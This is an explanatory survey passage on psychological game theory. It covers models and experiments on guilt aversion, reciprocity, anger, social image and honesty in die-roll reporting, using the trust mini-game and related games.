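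Fear of blame can even stop someone from being kind. In another of the 2007 examples, Ann privately learns whether times are good or bad, which are equally likely. If she stays out, Bob gets 2. If she goes in, he gets 8 in good times and nothing in bad times. She has no money at stake, and he sees only what he gets. With simple guilt, she stays out in bad times because getting 2 disappoints him less than getting nothing. With guilt-from-blame, there is an equilibrium in which she goes in even when times are bad. If Bob got 2, he would suspect her of staying out in good times and costing him 6, and he would blame her more than if he got nothing.

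In *The Power of Shame and the Rationality of Trust* (2008), Tadelis tested whether trustees behave differently when the truster will find out what they did. The experiments included games like the noisy one, where a trustee who grabbed the money could pass it off as bad luck, and games in which the truster learned what the trustee had done. Trustees were less willing to betray trust when they would be exposed, and trusters seemed to anticipate this.

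Exposure doesn't change anyone's monetary payoff, so altruism, inequity aversion and simple guilt all predict that it will make no difference. Tadelis's result therefore shows that something else influenced his subjects, though some of them may have felt simple guilt as well. The result is weaker evidence for guilt-from-blame in particular. Tadelis attributed it to shame, which he described as imposed by what others believe, and a trustee who feels shame may care little about how much the truster expected. Separating the two would require keeping the trustee exposed while varying the truster's expectations.

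### When nobody knows the other person's θ

So far the truster has known the trustee's θ, an assumption that Battigalli and Dufwenberg called "farfetched" in 2007. Attanasi and colleagues analyzed the trust mini-game when only the trustee knows θ and the truster has to guess it. Their payoffs differ slightly from the ones used here, but the same reasoning applies.

Suppose first that everyone knows the truster cares only about money. A trustee with θ below 0.4 grabs regardless of his beliefs, and one with θ above 0.8 shares if he reasons from her trust as described above. Battigalli (2025) concludes in the lecture slides *Trust and Guilt Aversion* that the truster should therefore trust if she thinks θ is more likely than not to be above 0.8. By the same logic, she should keep if she thinks θ is more likely than not to be below 0.4.

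Her decision is harder when some trustees have intermediate values of θ. Suppose she thinks that 30 per cent of trustees have a θ below 0.4, 30 per cent are between 0.4 and 0.8, and 40 per cent are above 0.8. The chance of sharing is then between 40 and 70 per cent, and she should trust only if more than a third of the middle group will share. A trustee in that group shares if β, the probability he thinks she gave to sharing, is above 0.4/θ. For θ = 0.6 that means above two thirds, so two equally guilt-prone trustees may behave differently because one of them thinks she was more confident. She therefore has to guess both how guilt-prone trustees are and what they think she expects.

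In this model, people who know nothing about each other should hold a wide range of beliefs, many of them far from certain. If θ were common knowledge, beliefs should move to the extremes, because a truster could be sure that a trustee with a θ of 2 would share and that one with a θ of 0.1 wouldn't.

Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure of Belief–Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, compared the two situations experimentally. They used a structured questionnaire to work out how far guilt and reciprocity motivated each trustee. In the main treatment, both members of each pair saw the trustee's answers and knew that the other had seen them. According to the 2015 paper, which describes an early version of the experiment, beliefs did tend to be extreme when the answers were disclosed, and were mostly intermediate when they weren't. Disclosure also changed behaviour. This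 suggests that participants in ordinary trust experiments are unsure about their partner's motives, and that a theory in which everyone knows θ will misdescribe their beliefs even if it is right about guilt.

The truster may be prone to guilt as well. When researchers draw both players from the same pool of volunteers, trustees are unlikely to be the only ones who feel it, although Attanasi and colleagues think that the role itself might trigger guilt. A guilt-prone truster cares about what the trustee expects. Suppose he is sure that she will trust him, and plans to grab. He expects 14, so keeping would let him down by 9 and would be worth only 5 − 9θ to her. If her θ is above 5/9, she trusts him, knowing that she will get nothing. He doesn't feel guilty about grabbing, because she expected nothing. This equilibrium is efficient, in the sense that any other ending would leave somebody with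 less money. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved in 2007 that in any game form without chance moves, players who are sufficiently prone to simple guilt can sustain every efficient ending.

It's hard to believe that many people would give up 5 to avoid disappointing someone who intends to take everything. Battigalli mentions a modified version in which expectations count only up to a legitimate limit, such as an equal split of the largest total. With a limit of 10, the truster would need a θ above 1 to behave like this.

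Even a remote possibility of such motives weakens the argument that trust reveals high expectations. If a trustee thinks the truster may have acted out of guilt, he need not conclude that her α was at least one half. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that this explains the low guesses in the 2006 experiment. The explanation fits the data, but so would any other motive that leads people to trust without much hope of getting their money back.

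### Guilt that nobody feels

A trustee who shares to avoid guilt doesn't feel any. He gets 10 and has a clear conscience, but the prospect of guilt determines what both players earn. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call such an emotion counterfactual.

The formula also limits how much guilt anyone can feel in the mini-game. A trustee who knows what the truster expected grabs only if his guilt would be less than the 4 he gains, so nobody feels more than 4 units of guilt. The people who feel guilty are moderately guilt-prone and found grabbing just about worthwhile, while people with a very high θ share and feel no guilt, unless the truster expected very little. Asking participants after the experiment how guilty they feel would therefore be a poor way to find out how much guilt matters.

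Psychologists have mostly studied people who already feel guilty, particularly their urge to make amends, known as repair behaviour. In the simple guilt model, people only anticipate guilt and take it into account when they choose. Suppose the trustee could send money back after grabbing. Each unit he returned would cost him 1 and relieve his guilt by θ, so he would return something only if θ was above 1, and he would stop as soon as the truster had what she originally expected. The model therefore can't describe someone who gives in to temptation, feels worse than he thought he would, and then goes out of his way to make up for it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge in their survey that leaving out this urge may be a serious restriction. Battigalli's lecture slides credit the researchers who ran the disclosure experiment with a model that includes it.

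## Reciprocity and anger: responding to intentions

A guilt-averse person shares because somebody expects a lot from him, while a reciprocal person shares because somebody has treated him well. A reciprocal person also retaliates against those who have treated him badly, even when it costs him money. To do either, he has to judge how kind the other person was, and he can't judge that from the money alone.

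Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate the problem with a game in which Ann can stop, leaving Bob with 5, or let him choose. If he chooses, he can take 9 and leave her 1, or give her 9 and keep 1. Letting him choose is generous if Ann expects him to take the 9, but if she expects him to give it to her, she is trying to leave him with 1 instead of 5. She makes the same move in both cases, so Bob has to work out what she expected him to do.

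Kindness also depends on what else the person could have done. Leaving someone with a payoff of 1 is kind if the only alternative was to leave him with nothing, unkind if the only alternative was to leave him with 3, and neither if there was no alternative.

### A formula for kindness

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, turned these two observations into a formula. One player's kindness to another is

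what he believes he is giving her − ½ · (the most he believes he could give her + the least).

Giving her the midpoint of the range counts as neutral. They saw no deep reason to choose the midpoint over another point inside the range, but it is simple, and they say the choice doesn't affect how the theory behaves qualitatively.

If Ann thinks Bob will take the 9 with probability p, she expects him to get 1 + 8p if she lets him choose. The midpoint between that and 5 is 3 + 4p. Her kindness is the difference, 4p − 2, which ranges from −2 when she is sure he will give to +2 when she is sure he will take.

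A reciprocal player maximises

own payoff + θ · (his kindness to her) · (her kindness to him),

where θ now stands for his reciprocity sensitivity. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so he gains by being kind to a kind person and unkind to an unkind one. He can't observe her kindness, because it depends on her beliefs, so he has to use his second-order belief.

Bob's kindness to Ann is −4 if he takes and +4 if he gives. With θ equal to 1, he prefers giving if p is above 0.75 and taking if it is below. If Ann is sure he will take the money, he wants to give it to her, and if she is sure he will give it to her, he wants to take it. So, as with the flowers and chocolates, there is no equilibrium in which she knows what he will do. In the only equilibrium, he takes the money with probability 0.75, and she correctly expects this.

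### The trust mini-game with a reciprocal trustee

Let α again be the probability the truster assigns to the trustee sharing. If she trusts him, she expects him to get 10α + 14(1 − α), or 14 − 4α. If she keeps, he gets 5. The midpoint of these two payoffs is 9.5 − 2α, so her kindness in trusting him is 4.5 − 2α.

The trustee can give her 10 or nothing, so his kindness is +5 if he shares and −5 if he grabs. Sharing is worth 10 + 5θ(4.5 − 2α) to him, and grabbing is worth 14 − 5θ(4.5 − 2α). He shares if θ is above 0.4/(4.5 − 2α).

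| Truster's α | Her kindness in trusting | Reciprocal trustee shares if θ is above | Guilt-averse trustee shares if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.09 | (never) |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

We can't compare the sizes of the two thresholds, because one θ multiplies an amount of money and the other multiplies a product of two amounts. But as α rises, the guilt-averse trustee has more reason to share and the reciprocal trustee has less. To the reciprocal trustee, a truster who expects nothing back is giving him 14, while one who is sure of getting 10 is giving him less and expects to gain herself. Experiments that try to separate the two motives rely on this difference.

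Trust is kind for every value of α in this game, so a trustee with θ above 0.16 always shares, and one with θ below 0.09 always grabs. In between, his behaviour depends on what he thinks she expects. With θ = 0.12, for example, he grabs if he thinks she is sure he will share, and shares if he thinks she is sure he will grab. In equilibrium he shares about 58 per cent of the time, and she trusts him because that is more than half. Under guilt aversion, by contrast, thinking that she expects him to share makes him more inclined to share.

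A trustee can feel reciprocity as he shares, because he thinks of the truster as kind while he rewards her. When he shares to avoid guilt, he never feels the guilt because sharing prevents it.

### Equilibria in which both players are unkind

In the model, reciprocity can produce quarrels as well as cooperation. In the opera and boxing example, suppose each person earns 2 for attending their favourite event together, 1 for attending the other's favourite together, and nothing if they go separately. In the quarrel, each goes to their favourite event alone, expecting the other to do the same. Each could give the other 2 by going along but gives nothing, so each has a kindness of −1. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, going alone is then worth θ and going along is worth 1 − θ, so both keep to the quarrel if θ is above one half.

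Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used a slightly different formula and proved what he called an unhappy theorem, that every game has at least one equilibrium in which neither player is kind. No set of rules can therefore guarantee that people part with positive feelings. The result doesn't carry over to games played in stages. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger found that in one version of the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to pass or stop, sufficiently reciprocal players are always kind to each other in equilibrium.

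The two models treat stakes differently. Rabin wanted fairness to matter less as its cost rises. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He argued that most people would turn down 10 cents out of a dollar, but hardly anyone would turn down 1 million dollars out of 10 million. He therefore scaled kindness so that it always lies between −1 and ½, and material payoffs outweigh it when the stakes are large enough. In the 2004 formula, kindness is an amount of money, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies the reciprocity term by a hundred. The quarrelling couple would then need a θ of only 0.05. Anyone applying the formula to large sums would have to assume that θ shrinks as the stakes grow, or else predict that the responder rejects 1 million dollars out of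 10 million.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger mainly wanted to handle games in which one player moves first. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second sees his move before choosing between the same two actions. Rabin's model requires treating this as a game with simultaneous moves, which has an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates no matter what, because she expected cooperation and still regards the first player as kind after he defects. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger instead assume that players treat every move as deliberate and reassess each other's kindness after it. Under this assumption, a second player who sees a defection always defects. If she sees cooperation, she cooperates if her θ is above 1, defects if it is below 0.5, and randomizes in between. The first player may still defect even when both are highly reciprocal, because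 each expects the other to be unkind.

### Can a self-interested act be kind?

The formula needs one correction, and economists disagree about how to make it. In an ultimatum game with only two offers, suppose the fair offer gives each player 5, while the greedy offer gives the proposer 9 and the responder 1 if she accepts, and nothing to either if she rejects. If the proposer expects rejection with probability p, the kindness of the greedy offer is −2 − p/2, so it is always unkind. But if the proposer could also set off a bomb that costs both players 100, the greedy offer's kindness would jump to 48.5 − p, because the worst he could do to her would be much worse. It is absurd to count the greedy offer as kind just because he didn't use the bomb.

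Both models therefore exclude wasteful options from the midpoint calculation. Rabin excludes an option if, given what the player believes the other will do, another option would be better for one of them and worse for neither. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger exclude it only if another option would be at least as good for everybody whatever the others did, and sometimes better for somebody.

The bomb fails both tests, but the two rules treat keeping differently in the trust mini-game. If α is above one half, the truster expects more than 5 from trusting, and the trustee gets at least 10. She therefore believes that keeping would leave them both worse off, so Rabin's rule excludes it. Trusting is then the only option left, and its kindness is zero. But a truster who cares only about money trusts only if α is at least one half. Under Rabin's rule, then, if she trusts because she expects to gain,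 a reciprocal trustee sees no kindness to reward and grabs.

Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, named this the Paradox of Trust. The paradox disappears under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's rule. Keeping still counts as an option because the truster would have done better by keeping if the trustee had grabbed, so trusting has a kindness of 4.5 − 2α for every value of α.

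Isoni and Sugden object that this rule has odd consequences elsewhere. They compare two games in which the first player can hold, leaving both players with 0, or send, which both are sure will give them 1 each. The second player could respond to sending with another option, but is sure not to. That option would give the first player ½ in both games, and the games differ only in what it would give the second player, −½ in the first and ½ in the second. Under the 2004 rule, sending is kind in the first game but not in the second, even though the second player's unused option is better in the second game.

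Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, conceded the point and revised the rule. They now ignore an option if another option would give the chooser at least as much whatever the other players did, and sometimes more. This makes sending neutral in both games and doesn't change the result in the trust mini-game. They say they have never come across another game in which the revision matters.

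They still reject Rabin's rule, partly because of the jump it creates. In the trust mini-game, the truster's kindness would be about 3.5 when α is just below one half and zero when it is just above, though her expectations have hardly changed. They also question whether the rule can treat a truster who keeps as knowingly wasteful. If everyone expected her to trust, keeping shows that she doesn't hold the beliefs we attributed to her, so we can't use them to conclude that she knew she was being wasteful. Finally, their rule can explain why workers put in more effort when a firm pays them more than it has to, but Rabin's can't if the firm does so for profit.

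The last argument assumes that the workers are responding to kindness, which Isoni and Sugden deny. They imagine a worker who reasons that the high wage was a clever way to raise profits, so she owes the firm nothing. In their view, someone who trusts and someone who repays that trust each do their part in an arrangement that benefits both, as long as the other does too. They call this reciprocal cooperation, and it is compatible with expecting to gain. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger reply that we still think of friends as kind when they treat us well partly because they enjoy our friendship.

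Both sides appeal to intuition here, but experiments could distinguish their theories. If trust is a gift, the trustee should be less willing to share when the truster is confident, but if it is the first half of a joint project, her confidence shouldn't make him less willing.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, proposed a rival model after using a questionnaire to find out how people judge kindness. In their model, kindness depends on both the outcome and the intention behind it. As Isoni and Sugden summarise it, a player is intentionally kind if she leaves the other better off than herself when she could have given him less. Trusting in the mini-game is then kind to the extent that the trustee ends up better off than the truster, by 14(1 − α) on average. The truster's kindness again falls as she becomes more confident that he will share, but now it reaches zero when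 she is sure, so the paradox returns in that case.

### Frustration and anger

Someone can also lash out without having judged anybody's kindness. In 2019 Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith published a model of anger that starts from a hypothesis in psychology, that people become aggressive when they don't get something they expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey explains how it works. A player's frustration at a given point in the game is

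what she expected to get at the start − the most she can still expect to get now,

or zero if that is negative.

Frustration resembles disappointment, but if disappointment caused aggression, the results would be strange. Imagine a woman who expects to receive 1 and unexpectedly gets the chance to take 2 or turn it down to hurt the other player. If she had planned to hurt him in this situation, she would end up with less than she expected and be disappointed, so her plan itself would give her a motive to hurt him. Under the frustration formula, she compares her expectation with the best she can still get, which is 2, so she isn't frustrated and takes the money.

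In this model, frustrated players want to hurt the people they blame, and its three versions differ in how they assign blame. Suppose Penny has ended up with less than she expected and can hit back at Abe, Ben or Don. Don had no choice to make. Ben could have prevented her loss, but the loss depended on a chance event he could not have predicted. Abe meant to cause it.

- Under simple anger, she blames everybody, so she goes after Don, because he is the one she can hurt most efficiently.
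- If she blames behaviour, she blames those who could have prevented her loss, and goes after Ben, who is easier to hurt than Abe.
- If she blames intentions, only Abe is left.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg think that how people assign blame is an empirical question, and that it may depend on how tired people are or how much beer they have drunk.

Anger and reciprocity can both explain why responders reject greedy offers in the ultimatum game. A responder who was certain of getting the fair 5 and now can get at most 1 has a frustration of 4. In the simple version of anger, each unit of money she leaves to the proposer lowers her utility by θ times her frustration. The proposer would keep 9 if she accepted, so accepting is worth 1 − 36θ to her, and she rejects the offer if θ is above 1/36. But a responder who was certain of a greedy offer isn't frustrated and accepts it, however prone to anger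 she is. Under reciprocity, she would still find the offer unkind, because its kindness depends on what the proposer believed.

The responder's frustration also depends on her own plan, because she expects to earn less if she plans to reject greedy offers. If she thinks the two offers equally likely, her frustration after a greedy one is 2 if she planned to accept it and 1.5 if she planned to reject it. For θ between 1/18 and 2/27, she is angry enough to abandon a plan to accept but not to carry out a plan to reject, so she can't be certain in advance what she will do.

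The theories also predict different behaviour by the proposer. A reciprocal proposer who expects the responder to reject a greedy offer may regard her as unkind for planning to do so, and may make the offer anyway to hurt her. Battigalli and Dufwenberg compare this to a street fight. This behaviour can't occur in the anger model, because nobody is frustrated before the game starts. The proposer maximises his expected money, so he makes the greedy offer only if he thinks she will probably accept it.

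In the trust mini-game, trust never frustrates the trustee, because it lets him earn more than he otherwise would. Grabbing, however, can frustrate the truster. Suppose she could pay to punish him after he grabbed. She expected 10α and can now get at most 0, so her frustration is 10α, the same shortfall that a guilt-averse trustee would feel guilty about. The more she counted on him, the angrier she gets. In reciprocity theory, by contrast, grabbing has a kindness of −5 whatever she expected.

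In this model, frustration changes what people want to do but isn't painful, whereas guilt in the 2007 model is painful but creates no new urges. Leaving out the pain of frustration may matter, since people presumably dislike being frustrated. Battigalli and colleagues (2019) treat the urge to punish as a distortion added to the utility a person actually experiences, so an angry choice can leave her worse off by her own standards.

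### Evidence that people respond to intentions

Rejections alone don't show that intentions matter in the ultimatum game. A responder who dislikes inequality would also reject an offer of 1 out of 10, because rejecting leaves both players equal, with nothing. To isolate the effect of intentions, a researcher has to hold the payoffs fixed and vary the other player's alternatives. Suppose the proposer offers 1 out of 10 and expects the responder to accept. By Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, the offer's kindness is −2 if he could have split the money equally, zero if he had no alternative, and +0.5 if his only alternative was to offer nothing. An inequity-averse responder would treat all three offers alike because the payoffs are the same.

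The early evidence was mixed. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) cite one experiment, by Bolton and colleagues (1996), in which only the final distribution of money seemed to matter. They list five other studies suggesting that people care about both the distribution and reciprocity, particularly when responding to unkindness.

A trust experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) bears more directly on the mini-game. According to Isoni and Sugden, people were more likely to give up money after another player had trusted them than when they faced the same choice without an earlier move by that player. Altruism and inequity aversion can't explain this, since the choice and the payoffs are the same. Reciprocity can, because a player who had no alternative wasn't being kind. But guilt might explain it too. A truster who gives up a sure 5 shows that she expects something, so the trustee may think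 that grabbing would disappoint her more than it would disappoint a player who never had a choice.

Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested the 2004 theory by asking participants for their first- and second-order beliefs in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. About 80 per cent of first movers made the choice that was best for them financially, best for a reciprocal player with their beliefs, or both. The remaining 20 per cent were almost always kinder than the theory predicts. Second movers behaved in line with the theory in both games.

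The 80 per cent figure is weak support for reciprocity, because it includes people who may only have been maximising their own earnings. The overly kind first movers must have had some other motive, such as altruism, or have misjudged the situation. Participants' beliefs were accurate on average in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the ultimatum game, so an equilibrium analysis of the ultimatum game would have wrongly assumed correct beliefs.

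## Esteem, image and social norms

Guilt, reciprocity and anger all concern what people do to one another. People also care what others think of them, including others who gain or lose nothing from their actions. People have an image concern if they want others to think well of them, apart from any later benefit. Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish opinions about what a person did from opinions about what the person is like.

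In the trust mini-game, the truster can tell from her own payoff whether the trustee shared. Suppose that, besides money, he cares only about what she will think he did, which is worth θ to him if she knows he shared and −θ if she knows he grabbed. Sharing is then worth 10 + θ and grabbing 14 − θ, so he shares if θ is above 2, whatever she expected of him, and an ordinary game can model this. Her beliefs make a difference only if she could be mistaken about what he did, as with guilt-from-blame, where he can pass off grabbing as bad luck. But she can never see his character, so she has to infer it from what he did, and her inference depends on how she thinks decent and selfish people behave.

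### Being thought a good person

Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a formula for concern about character, in the style of a 2006 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. The player maximises

own payoff + v · (good deeds − bad deeds) + r · (the audience's estimate of v),

where v is how much he cares about doing the right thing and r is how much he cares about being thought to.

Suppose half of all trustees are decent (v = 3) and half are selfish (v = 0). Sharing counts as one good deed and grabbing as one bad deed. If r is zero, selfish trustees grab and decent trustees share, because sharing is worth 13 to them and grabbing 11.

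Now let r be 2 for everyone. In equilibrium, half of the selfish trustees share. The audience then estimates v at 2 for anyone who shares, so the reputation is worth 4, which is what a selfish trustee gives up by sharing. If only decent trustees shared, the reputation would be worth 6, and selfish trustees would want to share too. If all trustees shared, the audience's estimate would fall to the average of 1.5, the reputation would be worth only 3, and selfish trustees would prefer to grab.

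The audience raises the proportion of trustees who share from 50 to 75 per cent. Selfish trustees would have no reason to share without an audience, but some now do, so the audience can no longer be sure that a person who shares is decent. Battigalli and Dufwenberg draw a parallel with charity, saying that people seldom give anonymously but are happy to give when others can see it.

Wanting to make a good impression can also make everybody behave alike. In Bernheim's clothing game, described earlier, everyone wears the fashionable colour, 1, although their favourites range from 0 to 2. If onlookers assumed that people wear their favourite colour, someone whose favourite is 1.8 would wear 1.4, halfway between his taste and the fashion. But everybody else would compromise in the same way, and onlookers who understood this would conclude from 1.4 that his favourite was 1.8. His best choice would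 then be 1.16, and after onlookers had adjusted to that too, 1.03. Each time onlookers adjust, people move closer to 1.

When everyone wears 1, onlookers have never seen anyone wear anything else, so the rules of probability don't determine what they should think of someone who does. The equilibrium depends on their assuming that he is an extremist. If they instead assumed that a person wearing 1.4 had a favourite of 1.4, the man with a favourite of 1.8 would lose only 0.32 by wearing 1.4, compared with 0.64 by wearing 1, and conformity would break down.

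Some people want to keep others from knowing what they are like, rather than to look good or average. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2017) modelled privacy this way. In their model, a person whom others can observe either changes his behaviour to blend in or does as he likes and suffers from being identified. Hupkau and Maniquet (2018) assume that people dislike being mistaken for something they are not, so a capable person may turn down a useful service because asking for it would make him look less capable.

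A person can also want to think well of his own abilities. Mannahan (2019) shows that such a person may go without sleep before an exam, accepting a bad result to avoid the risk of finding out that his ability is low.

### Why people give exactly half

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Typically, 20 to 30 per cent of givers hand over exactly half. A dislike of inequality doesn't easily explain this. If the displeasure grows smoothly with inequality, a tiny departure from an equal split is hardly unpleasant, while the extra penny kept is worth as much as any other. Even a very fair-minded giver should therefore keep slightly more than half.

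Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, add the assumption that givers also want others to think them fair. Below half, a fair-minded giver minds giving up an extra dollar less than a selfish one does, because he welcomes the more equal split, so he can distinguish himself by giving more. This no longer works above half, where an extra dollar makes the split less equal and he minds giving it up more than the selfish giver does. Givers who care enough about fairness therefore all give exactly half. Nobody gives slightly less, because they would save little and look much less fair.

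Andreoni and Bernheim tested the theory by letting chance hide the giver's choice. Each of 59 pairs of students had $20 to divide. Each giver faced four versions of the game, in which the probability that chance decided the split instead of the giver was 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Everybody knew the probability, but the recipient couldn't tell whether the giver or chance had decided. In one group, chance gave the recipient either $0 or $20, and in the other either $1 or $19. At the end, the experimenters made public who the giver was in each pair and how the money was split, but not whether the giver had chosen the split.

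In the group where chance gave $1, 69 per cent of givers gave half when the giver always decided, and only one of the 29 gave $1. When chance decided 75 per cent of the time, 34 per cent gave half and 48 per cent gave $1. In the other group, the share giving half also fell, but those who kept the money gave $0, and nobody gave $1 in any version. Giving $1 was therefore attractive mainly when chance might have been responsible for the gift. The share giving nothing in the $1 group fell from 17 to 10 per cent, so a few people may have given up a dollar to make their choice look like the result of chance.

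Altruism and inequity aversion can't explain these changes, because each split gives the same money to the same people whatever the probability. But the result doesn't show whether givers wanted to be thought fair, only to hide what they had done, or to avoid blame, since hiding the choice serves all three purposes. Andreoni and Bernheim also didn't try to separate a concern for image in itself from the fear that fellow students would treat selfish people worse afterwards. That fear would have been reasonable, because their subjects attended the same university and learned each other's outcomes.

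In other experiments, many givers gave up part of the money to leave the game, provided the recipient wouldn't find out. The theory explains this too, since a giver who leaves unnoticed can keep most of the money without looking selfish.

### Reporting a die roll

What others believe about a person's actions matters most when they can't see those actions. In an experiment that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013 and many others have since copied, participants roll a die in private and report the result. The experimenter pays them in proportion to the number they report, except that a six pays nothing. Nobody can check, so a person who cares only about money reports a five. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi concluded that about 20 per cent of people lied as much as they could and 39 per cent behaved as if they were honest. A sizeable proportion cheated a little, for example by claiming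 a four.

If lying had a fixed cost for each unit of exaggeration, people would either tell the truth or exaggerate all the way to five, the highest-paying report. A cost that rises more steeply for bigger lies can explain partial lying, but then people should tell bigger lies when the pay is higher. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the pay and found no effect.

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, assume instead that people mind being thought to cheat. If we count a six as zero, the player maximises

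reported number − θ · (how far the audience thinks he exaggerated, on average),

where θ is his sensitivity to suspicion. He doesn't mind cheating as such. He may even feel bad after an honest report, if the audience doubts it.

Full honesty is never an equilibrium. If everybody told the truth, the audience would believe every report, so a person who rolled a two could claim a five without arousing suspicion, gaining 3 and losing nothing.

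Everybody claiming a five is not an equilibrium if θ is above 2. The audience would learn nothing from the claim, so they would think the true roll was equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 5. The average exaggeration would then be 2.5, and claiming a five would be worth 5 − 2.5θ. Claiming a six pays nothing, but nobody would suspect it of being an exaggeration, so it is worth 0. If θ is above 2, that is better than claiming a five.

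Any equilibrium with a higher θ must therefore involve some lying, but not everyone can tell the biggest lie. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg concentrate on an equilibrium in which nobody reports less than he rolled and people use every possible report. Since claiming a six is worth 0, every other report must also be worth 0, or people would switch to the better one. The audience's suspicion must therefore grow with the report at the rate that keeps all reports worth 0, and the frequency of lies adjusts until it does. The equilibrium when θ is 3 is as follows.

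| Reported number | Share if all were honest | Share in equilibrium | Exaggeration the audience suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a six) | 16.7% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.4% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 17.9% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 26.8% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 37.5% | 1.67 |

In the model, a person who rolls a four reports it three times out of four and otherwise claims a five, while one who rolls a six reports it only about one time in nine. Some people tell the truth, some lie a little and some lie as much as they can, even though everyone has the same θ. The data therefore don't prove that the population contains honest people, partial liars and liars as separate types.

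Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg call the match with the 2013 data "eerily similar", and the model reproduces its general shape, with too many fours and even more fives. It fits less well at the bottom. If 39 per cent of people were honest and only they admitted to a six, about 6.5 per cent of reports would be sixes, compared with 1.8 per cent in the table. A different θ or a mixture of people might fit better.

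The model has many other equilibria. For any θ of at least 1, there is one in which everybody claims a six, because the audience assumes that anyone who claims a better-paid number is lying as much as possible. In others, people sometimes report a number that pays less than the one they rolled. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg cite a small study of nuns that gives this some support, since nobody in it reported either of the two best-paid numbers. They chose the equilibrium in the table because they find it the most plausible. Its fit therefore shows that the theory can produce the observed pattern, but the theory also allows other patterns.

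One treatment in the 2013 experiment seems to contradict the theory. The researchers made it impossible to connect a report to a person, and the reports did not change significantly. According to the theory, everyone should have claimed a five when there was no audience. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that anonymity did increase the most profitable lies in some other experiments. They also suggest that people may care about what an observer *would* conclude, even if nobody is observing. But if an imagined audience has the same effect as a real one, experiments on anonymity can no longer count against the theory.

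### When the audience sees the die

Partial lying disappears from the model if the audience sees the roll as well as the report. The suspected exaggeration then equals the actual one, so each extra unit claimed earns 1 and lowers utility by θ. People report honestly if θ is above 1 and claim a five if it is below. With θ at 3, everyone in the table would tell the truth.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, tested whether people lie less when the experimenter can see the truth. They had a computer make the random draw so that they could recover the true result, and kept participants anonymous so that nobody would fear being excluded from later experiments. People exaggerated significantly less than when only they knew the result, and nobody reported less than they had drawn. If people simply disliked lying, it would have made no difference whether the experimenter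 could see the draw.

The same paper combines the results of 90 earlier studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average earnings of an honest group and 1 is the most anyone could claim, the average report was 0.234. People therefore gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The size of the possible gain, which ranged from a few cents to $50, made little difference, and people who reported repeatedly lied less, if anything. In almost every treatment with six equally likely outcomes, people claimed the second-best outcome more than one time in six, so partial lying was not limited to the original experiment.

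These patterns fit many theories, so Abeler and colleagues ran other tests with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn with a high-paying and a low-paying result. When they raised the probability of the high-paying result from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people with a low-paying draw who lied about it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying itself can't explain this, because the lie is the same in both cases. A concern for appearing honest can explain it, because a claim to have drawn the high-paying result is more believable when that result is common.

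Only two of the models they examined passed all the tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. In their framework, people who cared only about seeming honest would often all make the same report, which never happens in the data. This conclusion doesn't apply directly to Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, in which everyone has the same θ and people mind how much others think they cheated rather than how likely others think it is that they lied. Still, some people in these experiments probably dislike lying for its own sake, which the formula leaves out.

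### What people do and what they approve of

A truster can be certain that the trustee will grab and still think that the trustee ought to share. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls beliefs about what others will do empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others think one ought to do normative expectations. The two often agree, because people tend to approve of what is common and do what others approve of, but they can differ. For example, most people may expect colleagues to exaggerate their expenses without thinking it right.

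Simple guilt depends only on empirical expectations, so it gives a trustee no reason to share with a truster who expects nothing. A trustee who follows social norms may share anyway, because he thinks the truster would disapprove if he kept everything. Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote a definition of social norms by Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018) that requires widely shared views about how people ought to behave, so a habit that everybody has is not a norm in this sense if nobody thinks people ought to follow it. The 50–50 "norm" that Andreoni and Bernheim explain is a regularity in behaviour. Their theory assumes a shared idea of what is fair, but not that givers feel obliged to meet it.

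Abeler and colleagues also tested whether people lie more when they think others do. Participants read about a possible experiment and imagined two of its outcomes, which differed between groups. This shifted their beliefs about other people's reports by more than 20 percentage points but didn't significantly change their own reports. Empirical expectations seem to have had little influence on lying in this setting. The test did not manipulate normative expectations, since nothing in the description suggested that lying was more or less acceptable. Abeler and colleagues treat shared disapproval of lying as one possible source of the cost of lying, so respect for a norm may account for some of the honesty they observed.

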